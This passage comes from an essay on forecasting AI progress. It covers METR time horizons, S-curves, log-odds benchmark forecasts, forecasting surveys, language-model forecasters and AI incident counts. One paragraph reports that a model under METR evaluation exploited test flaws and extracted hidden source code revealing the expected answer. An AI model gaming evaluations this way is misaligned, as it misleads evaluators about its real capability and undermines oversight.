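Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible, so it would be unfair to count their curve as a failed prediction. But a forecaster who had chosen that curve for its small error on known data would have been badly wrong within weeks.

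### When the past can't choose the curve

METR had considered an S-curve and rejected it, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. The equation shows how closely they match. If E is the value that pure exponential growth would give, an S-curve with ceiling γ gives

h = E / (1 + E/γ).

When the exponential E is at 50 minutes, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes is at 47.6 minutes, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 minutes is at 49.8. Measurements that are uncertain by a factor of two can't detect a 4% difference, so the early data provide almost no evidence about the ceiling. This is a reason against fitting an S-curve with an unknown ceiling, but it also means that a good fit to an exponential is no evidence that there is no ceiling.

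A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's newer data illustrates the same point with four curves: a steady exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four matched the known results about equally well, with a Brier score of 0.067 for predicting success on individual tasks, but they gave very different forecasts. They tied again when the reanalysis added back older models, starting with GPT-2. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis lets each AI system depart from the trend by its own amount, which absorbs most of the error from a wrong trend. Comparing forecasts for models outside the data would be more informative, although METR's record is too short to allow many such comparisons.

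The question can't be settled from the record, but Ge and colleagues offer a reason to expect a plateau. Their main model treats the time horizon as a product of two abilities, one from the underlying language model and the other from training it to reason step by step. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They estimate inflections on 21 November 2024 for the underlying ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. While one levels off, the other can keep the total rising. After both have levelled off, growth stops unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

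In a simplified case, the product of two equal S-curves whose inflections are well apart provably grows roughly like e^(2x), then like e^x, and then stops. The growth rate therefore falls before the plateau, but METR's fitted growth rate rose after 2023. The fitted model avoids this conflict because it assumes reasoning contributes nothing until companies start training for it. That assumption is sensible, but a third breakthrough would enter the model the same way, and the model can't predict whether or when one will come.

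### A default for how long trends last

In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticises the S-curve. He lists it with forecasts by the United Nations, which kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and by energy analysts, who kept expecting the growth of solar power to stall. Every exponential must flatten eventually, he argues, but that is no reason to expect it to flatten just when someone happens to be looking. He treats the curve as a prediction, which its creators said it was not, but his point about timing holds for anyone who uses it as one.

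For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes a default called Lindy's law: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we probably aren't seeing the trend very near its beginning or its end. If every point in its life is equally likely to be the present, a trend that is *a* years old lasts at least *t* more years with probability

a / (a + t).

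Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, as he says. He describes seven more years as the average, but under this formula seven is the median, and the average is infinite.

Applied to the same trend at the end of 2023, nearly five years after GPT-2, the default would have given a median end date in late 2028 and about a 6% chance of a change by the end of April 2024. Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace changed that April. This one case doesn't refute the default, which allows for unlikely events, but it shows that the default can fail within months.

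More tests of this kind wouldn't help much. Suppose a trend lasts six years, and someone applies the default at the end of each of the first five. The forecasts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 more years, and the outcomes are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two forecasts are too short, one is right and two are too long. The errors balance in this way for a trend of any length, so the default is right on average by construction and can't identify the trends that are about to end.

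The default's estimate also depends on when the trend began. If the current trend dates from early 2024, it was two years old in early 2026, and the chance of a change within two more years was 50% instead of 22%. The default estimates only how long a trend will last, not how it will change. The 2024 change was an acceleration, which a forecaster worried about a plateau might not have considered. Alexander prefers to model what drives the trend, such as data centre construction, and offers the default for people who don't trust any such model.

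### The Epoch index and its break

A forecaster can extend the Epoch index with a straight line, without taking logarithms, but the slope has increased. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

The two open-ended measures agree fairly well once they are in comparable units. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. At that rate, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. Eight points a year is 1.6 doublings, or about threefold growth, matching the pace that *METR Time Horizons* gives for the period before 2024. Some of this agreement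 is automatic, because METR's time horizons are among the index's inputs, but the agreement still suggests that one method, a straight line on a suitable scale, can forecast both measures between breaks.

A forecaster in early 2024 would have missed the break by extending the old line. The forecast would have been 7 points too low after one year and 14 points too low after two. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

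The same exercise is possible with time horizons, although METR hadn't yet invented the measure when the forecast would have been made. On the new tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. Growth of 3 times a year would have brought this to about 34 minutes when Claude Opus 4.5 came out two years later, but METR measured 320 minutes. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of nine, or 3.2 doublings. On the old tasks, the starting value is 8.5 minutes, the forecast is 81 minutes and the measured value is 289 minutes, so the forecast is still too low, but by a factor of 3.6. The last-value method would have been too low by 6.5 doublings on the new tasks, about twice the error of the growth forecast.

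A line with a break would have fitted better, but nobody could have drawn it in April 2024, because there were no data from after the break. A forecaster can instead fix a rule in advance, such as fitting only the last two years. Forecasts made this way adapt to a new pace within a year or two, but they also react to noise.

There may have been another break in late 2025. METR studied how much AI tools were speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal version of the capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most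 informative.

A faster pace at one company also doesn't necessarily change the best score in the industry. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. The Russian technology site ixbt, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. These figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the 17% difference between them is weak evidence of a break in the trend and no evidence of a slowdown.

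### Above 16 hours

METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR added its warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Starting from 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, all three of METR's exponentials pass 16 hours between mid-March and the end of April 2026. The two-part model by Ge and colleagues stays close to METR's older trend until about 3 July and then levels off. The rival forecasts therefore diverge only at values too high for METR to measure reliably.

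The measurements become unreliable at this level because none of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. For the strongest models, results on easier tasks therefore largely determine where the success curve crosses 50%. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a model does fail a few, the fit flattens the whole curve and moves the crossing point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. Other reasonable curves give values for Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

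Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model had reached a plateau.

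Evidence from later in 2026 points towards continued growth. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update used much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff judged none of the results useful. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that success on the company's own research work also rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Those percentages depend on which tasks staff chose to hand over, which may have changed as the models improved.

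None of this shows whether the doubling time is still about four months or has lengthened to seven. As a stopgap, forecasters can follow the 80% time horizon, which is shorter and so stays within the range of the tasks for longer. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted METR's warning. But the 80% value is more sensitive to the choice of curve, and reasonable alternatives raise it by up to 100% for recent models. Two more doublings would also bring it to 16 hours.

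## Forecasting benchmark scores by statistics and by judgement

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, whereas a time horizon has no known upper limit. A straight line ignores the limit on scores, so the one through the MMLU scores passed 100% in 2025. A rising line also gives scores below zero if it is extended far enough backwards. It gets the rate of change wrong near 0% and 100% too, because the same improvement in an AI system adds fewer points there than near 50%.

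### Straight lines on the log-odds scale

The usual remedy is to convert the scores to log-odds before fitting the line. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The odds, p/(1 − p), are the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 80% means four successes for every failure, so the odds are 4 and the log-odds are about 1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a forecaster can extend a straight line through them without reaching an impossible value. The forecaster then converts the result back into a score with the S-shaped function σ, which always gives a value between 0 and 100%.

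| Score now | Log-odds | Score after the log-odds rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 73% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 98% |

The log-odds scale suits benchmark scores because, in the equation for those scores, the log-odds equal α(C − D), a fixed multiple of capability minus difficulty. The log-odds therefore follow a straight line if the best model's capability grows by the same amount every year, and they speed up if that growth speeds up, as it did on the Epoch index in 2024. Converting scores to log-odds corrects the shape of the forecast near 0% and 100% but does not reduce the uncertainty about the pace of progress.

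Converting scores to log-odds also magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On a test with 43 questions, going from 41 correct answers to 42 raises the log-odds by about 0.72, about the same as going from 50% to 67%. A perfect score has no finite log-odds. Forecasters can avoid both problems by fitting the S-curve to the counts of right and wrong answers (logistic regression), which gives less weight to the log-odds of scores near those limits.

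### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score on it was about 5% at its launch in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. Suppose a forecaster in May wanted to predict the best score in September, four months later. A straight line through the two scores gives

48 + 4 × (48 − 5)/10 ≈ 65%.

The log-odds of the two scores are −2.94 and −0.08, so a straight line through those gives

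−0.08 + 4 × (−0.08 + 2.94)/10 ≈ 1.07,

which converts back to about 74%. The reported score was 97.6%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The log-odds line missed by 23 points and the straight line by 32. But the log-odds line did slightly worse at predicting when the best score would reach 97.6%, giving a date about 13 months after May 2026, compared with about 12 months for the straight line. Both lines were far off because the log-odds rose more than three times as fast after May as before. Two scores also aren't enough to test a line, since a straight line can fit any two points perfectly on either scale.

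Part of the jump may come from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, compared with 50 at launch. If no model had ever solved the seven missing problems, the same answers would have scored about 56% in May, and the log-odds forecast for September would have been about 81%. Corrections to the answer key for the remaining problems could have raised the May score further. The scores also came from different kinds of systems, and the software around a model can change its score a great deal. The forecasts were probably still too low, but nobody can say by how much without running the May system on the corrected problems.

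### A two-step method

A new benchmark often has too few scores to fit a trend line. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore forecast benchmark scores using a general measure of capability, which has a longer record.

1. Take the models that set a record when they came out, and fit a straight line from release date to general capability: z = c × date + d.
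2. Take all the models with a score on the benchmark, and fit an S-curve from general capability to that score: score = σ(e × z + f).
3. Put a future date into the first equation, and put the resulting *z* into the second.

Computing power used in training can replace the date in step 1. They tried two measures of general capability. One is the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. As in chess, the rating only describes a model relative to the others in the pool.

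Substituting the first equation into the second gives

score = σ(ec × date + ed + f),

which is a straight line in log-odds again. The two-step method and the direct log-odds line therefore predict the same shape of curve, and differ only in how they estimate its slope and position. The two-step method can learn from models that never took the benchmark, in step 1, and from models that never set a record, in step 2. This should help as long as general capability keeps the same relation to the benchmark. It would fail if companies began training specifically for that benchmark.

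Pimpale and colleagues backtested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first using equations fitted to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean squared error on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, so 0.068 is about 7 percentage points.

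| Predictor of the benchmark score | Last step only, all models | Whole path from release date, record-setting models | Whole path from computing power, record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Computing power, directly | 0.102 | – | 0.119 |
| Release date, directly | 0.146 | 0.125 | – |

The two capability measures look more accurate in the first column than they would be in a real forecast, because that column tests only the second step. The test used each later model's actual principal component or Elo rating, which a forecaster doesn't have for next year's models. Nobody can calculate those numbers until the model has been built and either run on other benchmarks or had its answers voted on. The release date, which had the largest error, is the only predictor in that column that a forecaster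 can always supply in advance.

The other two columns show tests of the whole path. Either capability measure reduced the error when the forecast started from the release date, but the Elo rating made the error much worse when it started from computing power. These results come from very few record-setting models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

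### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast January 2026 scores on three harder benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, Cybench contains tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 represents the level of human experts. Scores on such tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into the prompts and software around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup, while the best public setup known to use it solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, except on RE-Bench, where they had no high-elicitation data.

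In a survey by AI Digest, 421 participants forecast scores on the same three benchmarks and two others, OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised two of the starting scores.

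| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Two-step forecast | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | – | 40% | 40.7% |

(The first two figures in the two-step column are for high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecasts, 54% and 55%, assume a simple setup, so record scores don't test them.)

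The statistical method and the survey median gave almost the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, where both were 6 or 7 points too high, and for Cybench, where both were 16 to 20 points too low. The survey did much better on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair to the statistical forecast, which assumed little elicitation, and the result of 1.13 comes from only five of the seven tasks. The two-step method's central estimate for reaching expert level was December 2026, about a year too late. Its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the forecast is hard to contradict and not very useful.

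The misses on Cybench and RE-Bench fit a warning in the original paper. Pimpale and colleagues wrote that their forecasts might be too cautious because most of the models behind them came from before companies began training models to reason at length. Unlike the equations, a human forecaster could take this change into account.

The miss on SWE-bench Verified may have more to do with the assumed ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score near 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem might still score only about 84%.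 This isn't a strict limit, since models had collectively passed 87% of the problems, and OpenAI found that models had seen some of them in training. But a forecaster who knew about the faulty tests would have had good reason to forecast a score below 87%.

### What people add to a trend

Judgement is the only method on the shortlist that lets a forecaster reason differently about each question. A forecaster can extend a trend on one benchmark, account for a ceiling on another, and consider whether companies will publish their results at all on a third. The written explanations in the AI Digest survey suggest that this freedom both helped and hurt the forecasts.

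On SWE-bench Verified, some participants argued that companies were training their models for the benchmark, which an extrapolation doesn't take into account. On Cybench, many expected companies to hide high scores because a model that is good at cyberattacks attracts scrutiny. This plausible reasoning made the forecasts worse. Some forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the highest average possible according to the information in the survey, so people, like extrapolations, can predict scores above a benchmark's ceiling.

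The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Before o3, the participants' median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and after o3 it was about 10% above, so the overall median fell between the two.

The survey median beat the last-value method on all five benchmarks, and by a wide margin on all but SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and repeating o3's score would have missed by 9. The participants' 80% intervals contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. This suggests good calibration, but only weakly, because everybody who answered a question faced the same outcome, so the evidence comes from five results and not several hundred. The same people did worse on revenue, which has no ceiling. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the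 result was $30.4 billion.

These participants were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Other groups' forecasts have been less accurate.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Participants forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively. Of the 172 questions, 38 had an answer by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

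| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. But the experts were further off on two climate questions, which weakens the case that knowledge of AI beats general forecasting skill. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more. A simpler explanation is that experts in both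 fields expected their technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI, where progress was fast, and hurt them on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

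However, this result covers all subjects, not only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to unlikely events that didn't happen and to quantities that move slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. The published summary doesn't score the AI questions separately, so we can't tell from it whether extending a trend would have beaten the experts on those questions. The low probabilities in the table give some reason to suspect it would have.

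The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Its fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the best score for 2026 will be at least that high, about four years earlier than the median expert predicted.

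The result is less dramatic when counted in problems solved. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. A forecaster should therefore predict a higher score than they expect from a typical leading model. The experts may have underestimated both AI progress and the noise in the test.

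People forecast too little progress on all four AI questions in the table, on the LEAP question, and on Cybench and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark here where the median forecast was clearly too high. Most of these results reflect the same few years of unusually fast progress in language models, so adjusting expert forecasts upwards would make them less accurate if progress slowed.

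### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now make judgement forecasts. A language model receives the question in words, can search the news, and gives a probability with reasons, whereas a time-series foundation model continues a list of numbers. The language model could therefore take into account that a test stops at 100% or that its questions have just changed. A forecaster could apply it to every series on the list because it costs little to run.

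The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasting systems with superforecasters. Half of each system's score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from questions that a program generates from economic, financial, conflict and Wikipedia data. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. It was also ahead of the superforecasters on the questions from markets and platforms alone, which no system with a named maker had done before.

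AI systems may have matched superforecasters earlier than forecasters expected, although what forecasters expected is disputed. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its summary of a LEAP survey that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, the earliest date from any group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this summary but says the full report gives a very different picture.

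The claim of parity has a serious weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges. Its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so they and the systems answered different questions, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The institute plans a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the results of another single round would also go out of date. It also reports that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, which gives it a reason to doubt the claim, but its objection about the dates is sound.

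The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions over the same months. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* cover a tournament from January to April 2026 and compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the leading bots on 99 questions, combining the forecasts within each team. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores favour the people, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03. The professionals' lead had shrunk to a size that could be due to chance, although nine of the ten still beat every individual bot.

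The bots did slightly better than the people on the 21 questions with numeric answers. Forecasts of capability measures and incident counts are also numeric, so the result is encouraging, but Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples.

Language models also often give inconsistent probabilities for related questions, which is a particular problem when forecasting benchmark scores. For example, a model might give a higher probability that the best score will pass 90% by December than that it will pass 80%, even though any score above 90% is also above 80%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a second model to read the first model's reasoning on a group of related questions and reconcile the answers. On ForecastBench questions, this removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score from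 0.152 to 0.138. Asking for the whole range of outcomes at once is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

### Does general accuracy carry over to AI?

No published comparison shows that language models that forecast well in general also forecast AI progress well. AI was one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, but the results don't include a separate score for it. The data questions on ForecastBench come from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, makes a similar criticism of all the main benchmarks for AI forecasters, which include questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

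Superforecasters earn the title by being accurate on general questions, but in the persuasion tournament they gave an average probability of less than 10% to what happened in AI. *AIA Forecaster* notes that skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another. A language model could fail in the same way, particularly if it learned from past questions on which the safest forecast was usually little change. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions, but on four of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey the median forecast was already too low, and extra weight on the starting score would have made it worse. The advice could have helped only on SWE-bench Verified, where the median was too high.

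*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is the one direct test of whether forecasting skill transfers between very different settings. Language models forecast the later stages of a computer strategy game, which researchers could play forward immediately to score the answers. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings in the game and rankings on ForecastBench's data questions was 0.43. Skill carried over to some extent, but a model's rank in one setting was a poor guide to its rank in the other. The models' errors on numerical questions were nearly five times as large at the longest lead time as at the shortest. The tournaments and benchmarks in which models match people mostly use questions that resolve within months, whereas many AI forecasts look years ahead.

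The people who build forecasting bots also have trouble judging them. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed builders of prize-winning bots and found that they often added complexity that didn't help and tested their changes haphazardly. As with human experts, a fair test needs forecasts recorded before the outcome. A forecaster who wants to use a language model on AI trends should therefore start recording the model's forecasts now, alongside those from a log-odds line and the last value on the same benchmarks, and score all of them when the results arrive.

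## Forecasting counts of AI incidents

AI incident counts include only events that somebody reports, and unlike benchmark tests, those events can't be rerun. The count is roughly the amount of AI use times the rate of harm per use times the chance that a harmful event is reported. It can therefore rise because reporting increases, even if harm does not.

Suppose AI use doubles in a year, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the chance that a harmful event reaches the database goes up by half. The incident count rises by 50% (2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5), even though the number of harmful events stayed the same and AI became safer to use. Extending the count into next year assumes that all three trends will continue, which they may not.

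Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three for one kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
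| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The number of entries grew much faster than the harm. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe safety tests or general concerns instead of individual cases, but even the individual cases tripled, from two to six. With numbers this small, the comparison is only an illustration. The estimates in the first two rows are also rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while harm per use fell at 59% and the probability that harm per use rose at 10%, with the remaining 31% undecided.

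### Why two databases disagree

The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because the OECD's software treats news articles as covering the same event only if they appear within four days of each other. A lawsuit months after an accident can therefore be counted as a new incident. The monitor also includes articles about general patterns. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

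The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its count depends on what a small group of people looks for. Most submissions (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, where reports of faked videos around an election led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

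The kinds of incident in the total have also changed. MIT, which uses a language model to sort the database's entries by type, finds that the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all entries. A trend line through the yearly totals therefore covers years with rather different mixes of incidents.

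There is no agreement on what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the unsettled cases, including near misses, repeats of the same failure, and one model harming many people in separate places. A forecaster can't settle these questions, but can say whether hazards count and whether a year's total covers events that happened that year or entries that editors added that year.

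### Poisson regression

Count regression usually starts from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is √λ. A Poisson regression lets the expected number change over time, most simply as

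ln λ = a + b × year.

This makes λ grow by the same percentage every year, so the central forecast is an exponential. Poisson regression differs from an ordinary exponential fit in how it weights the data and in the range around its forecast.

That range matters most when counts are small. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database over 128 months, or about 0.59 a month. A Poisson distribution with that mean gives a 56% chance of a month with no incidents, and 57% of the months had none. The paper also fitted an ARIMA model, which forecast 0.8 incidents a month with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5, although a count can't be negative. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8 gives a 95% chance of zero, one or two incidents.

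In the data behind one 2025 forecast, the yearly total for the whole database rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 215 in 2024. If the 2024 count came from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 149, its standard deviation would be about 12.2 (√149), and 215 would be 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. Either the underlying rate rose or the incidents weren't independent.

Incidents often aren't independent, since one scandal can send reporters looking for similar cases. The variance of the counts is then larger than the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. Abraham and colleagues give a variance of 12 to 14 times the mean in an analysis by date of report, but only 1.2 times for self-driving car incidents counted by the date they happened. The figures differ because of what was counted. The 75 self-driving incidents produced 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If every incident brought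 that many reports in a single month, the variance of the monthly number of reports would be 7.5 times the mean even if incidents followed a Poisson distribution, and uneven coverage would push it higher.

If the yearly totals had a variance of 12 times the mean, their standard deviation at a mean of 149 would be about 42, and 215 would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Counts with this much spread are usually modeled with the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is λ + αλ², where λ is the mean and α measures the extra spread. Two yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish growth from noise, but growth is the better explanation here because the total rose in every year from 2022 to 2025.

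### A forecast from a 2025 hackathon

A team at a 2025 hackathon produced the forecast behind those totals. They fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database, let the growth rate change in 2021, and gave recent years more weight. They then forecast 2022, 2023 and 2024, each using only data from earlier years, and compared the results with those of a naive method. The naive method scaled up the average of the last three years by the average recent growth.

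| Year | Recorded total | Model's forecast | Model's miss | Naive method's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 16 | 26 |

(The team didn't report the naive forecast for 2022. The miss of about 3 follows from the average.)

The naive method was closer in two of the three years, so the model's better average is due entirely to 2024. Without that year, the averages are 18 for the model and 12 for the naive method. Three outcomes are far too few to rank two methods, as the sample-size calculation for backtests showed. The test also used information that nobody forecasting 2022 could have had, because the team let the growth rate change in 2021 after seeing the totals climb from about then. A much simpler rule did about as well for 2024. Repeating the percentage growth from 98 to 149 gives 227,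 a miss of 12.

The 90% intervals contained all three outcomes, but the team had adjusted their width on the same three years. With a slightly narrower setting, the 2023 interval did not contain the outcome. Even without any adjustment, three hits would be weak evidence of 90% coverage, since intervals with a true coverage of 70% would contain all three outcomes 34% of the time (0.7³).

The team's headline forecast was that incidents would grow 6 to 11 times by 2030. They compared a 2030 interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 with 215, which they describe as the adjusted figure for 2025. But their table gives 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median forecast for 2025. Measured from 302, the growth is about 4 to 8 times.

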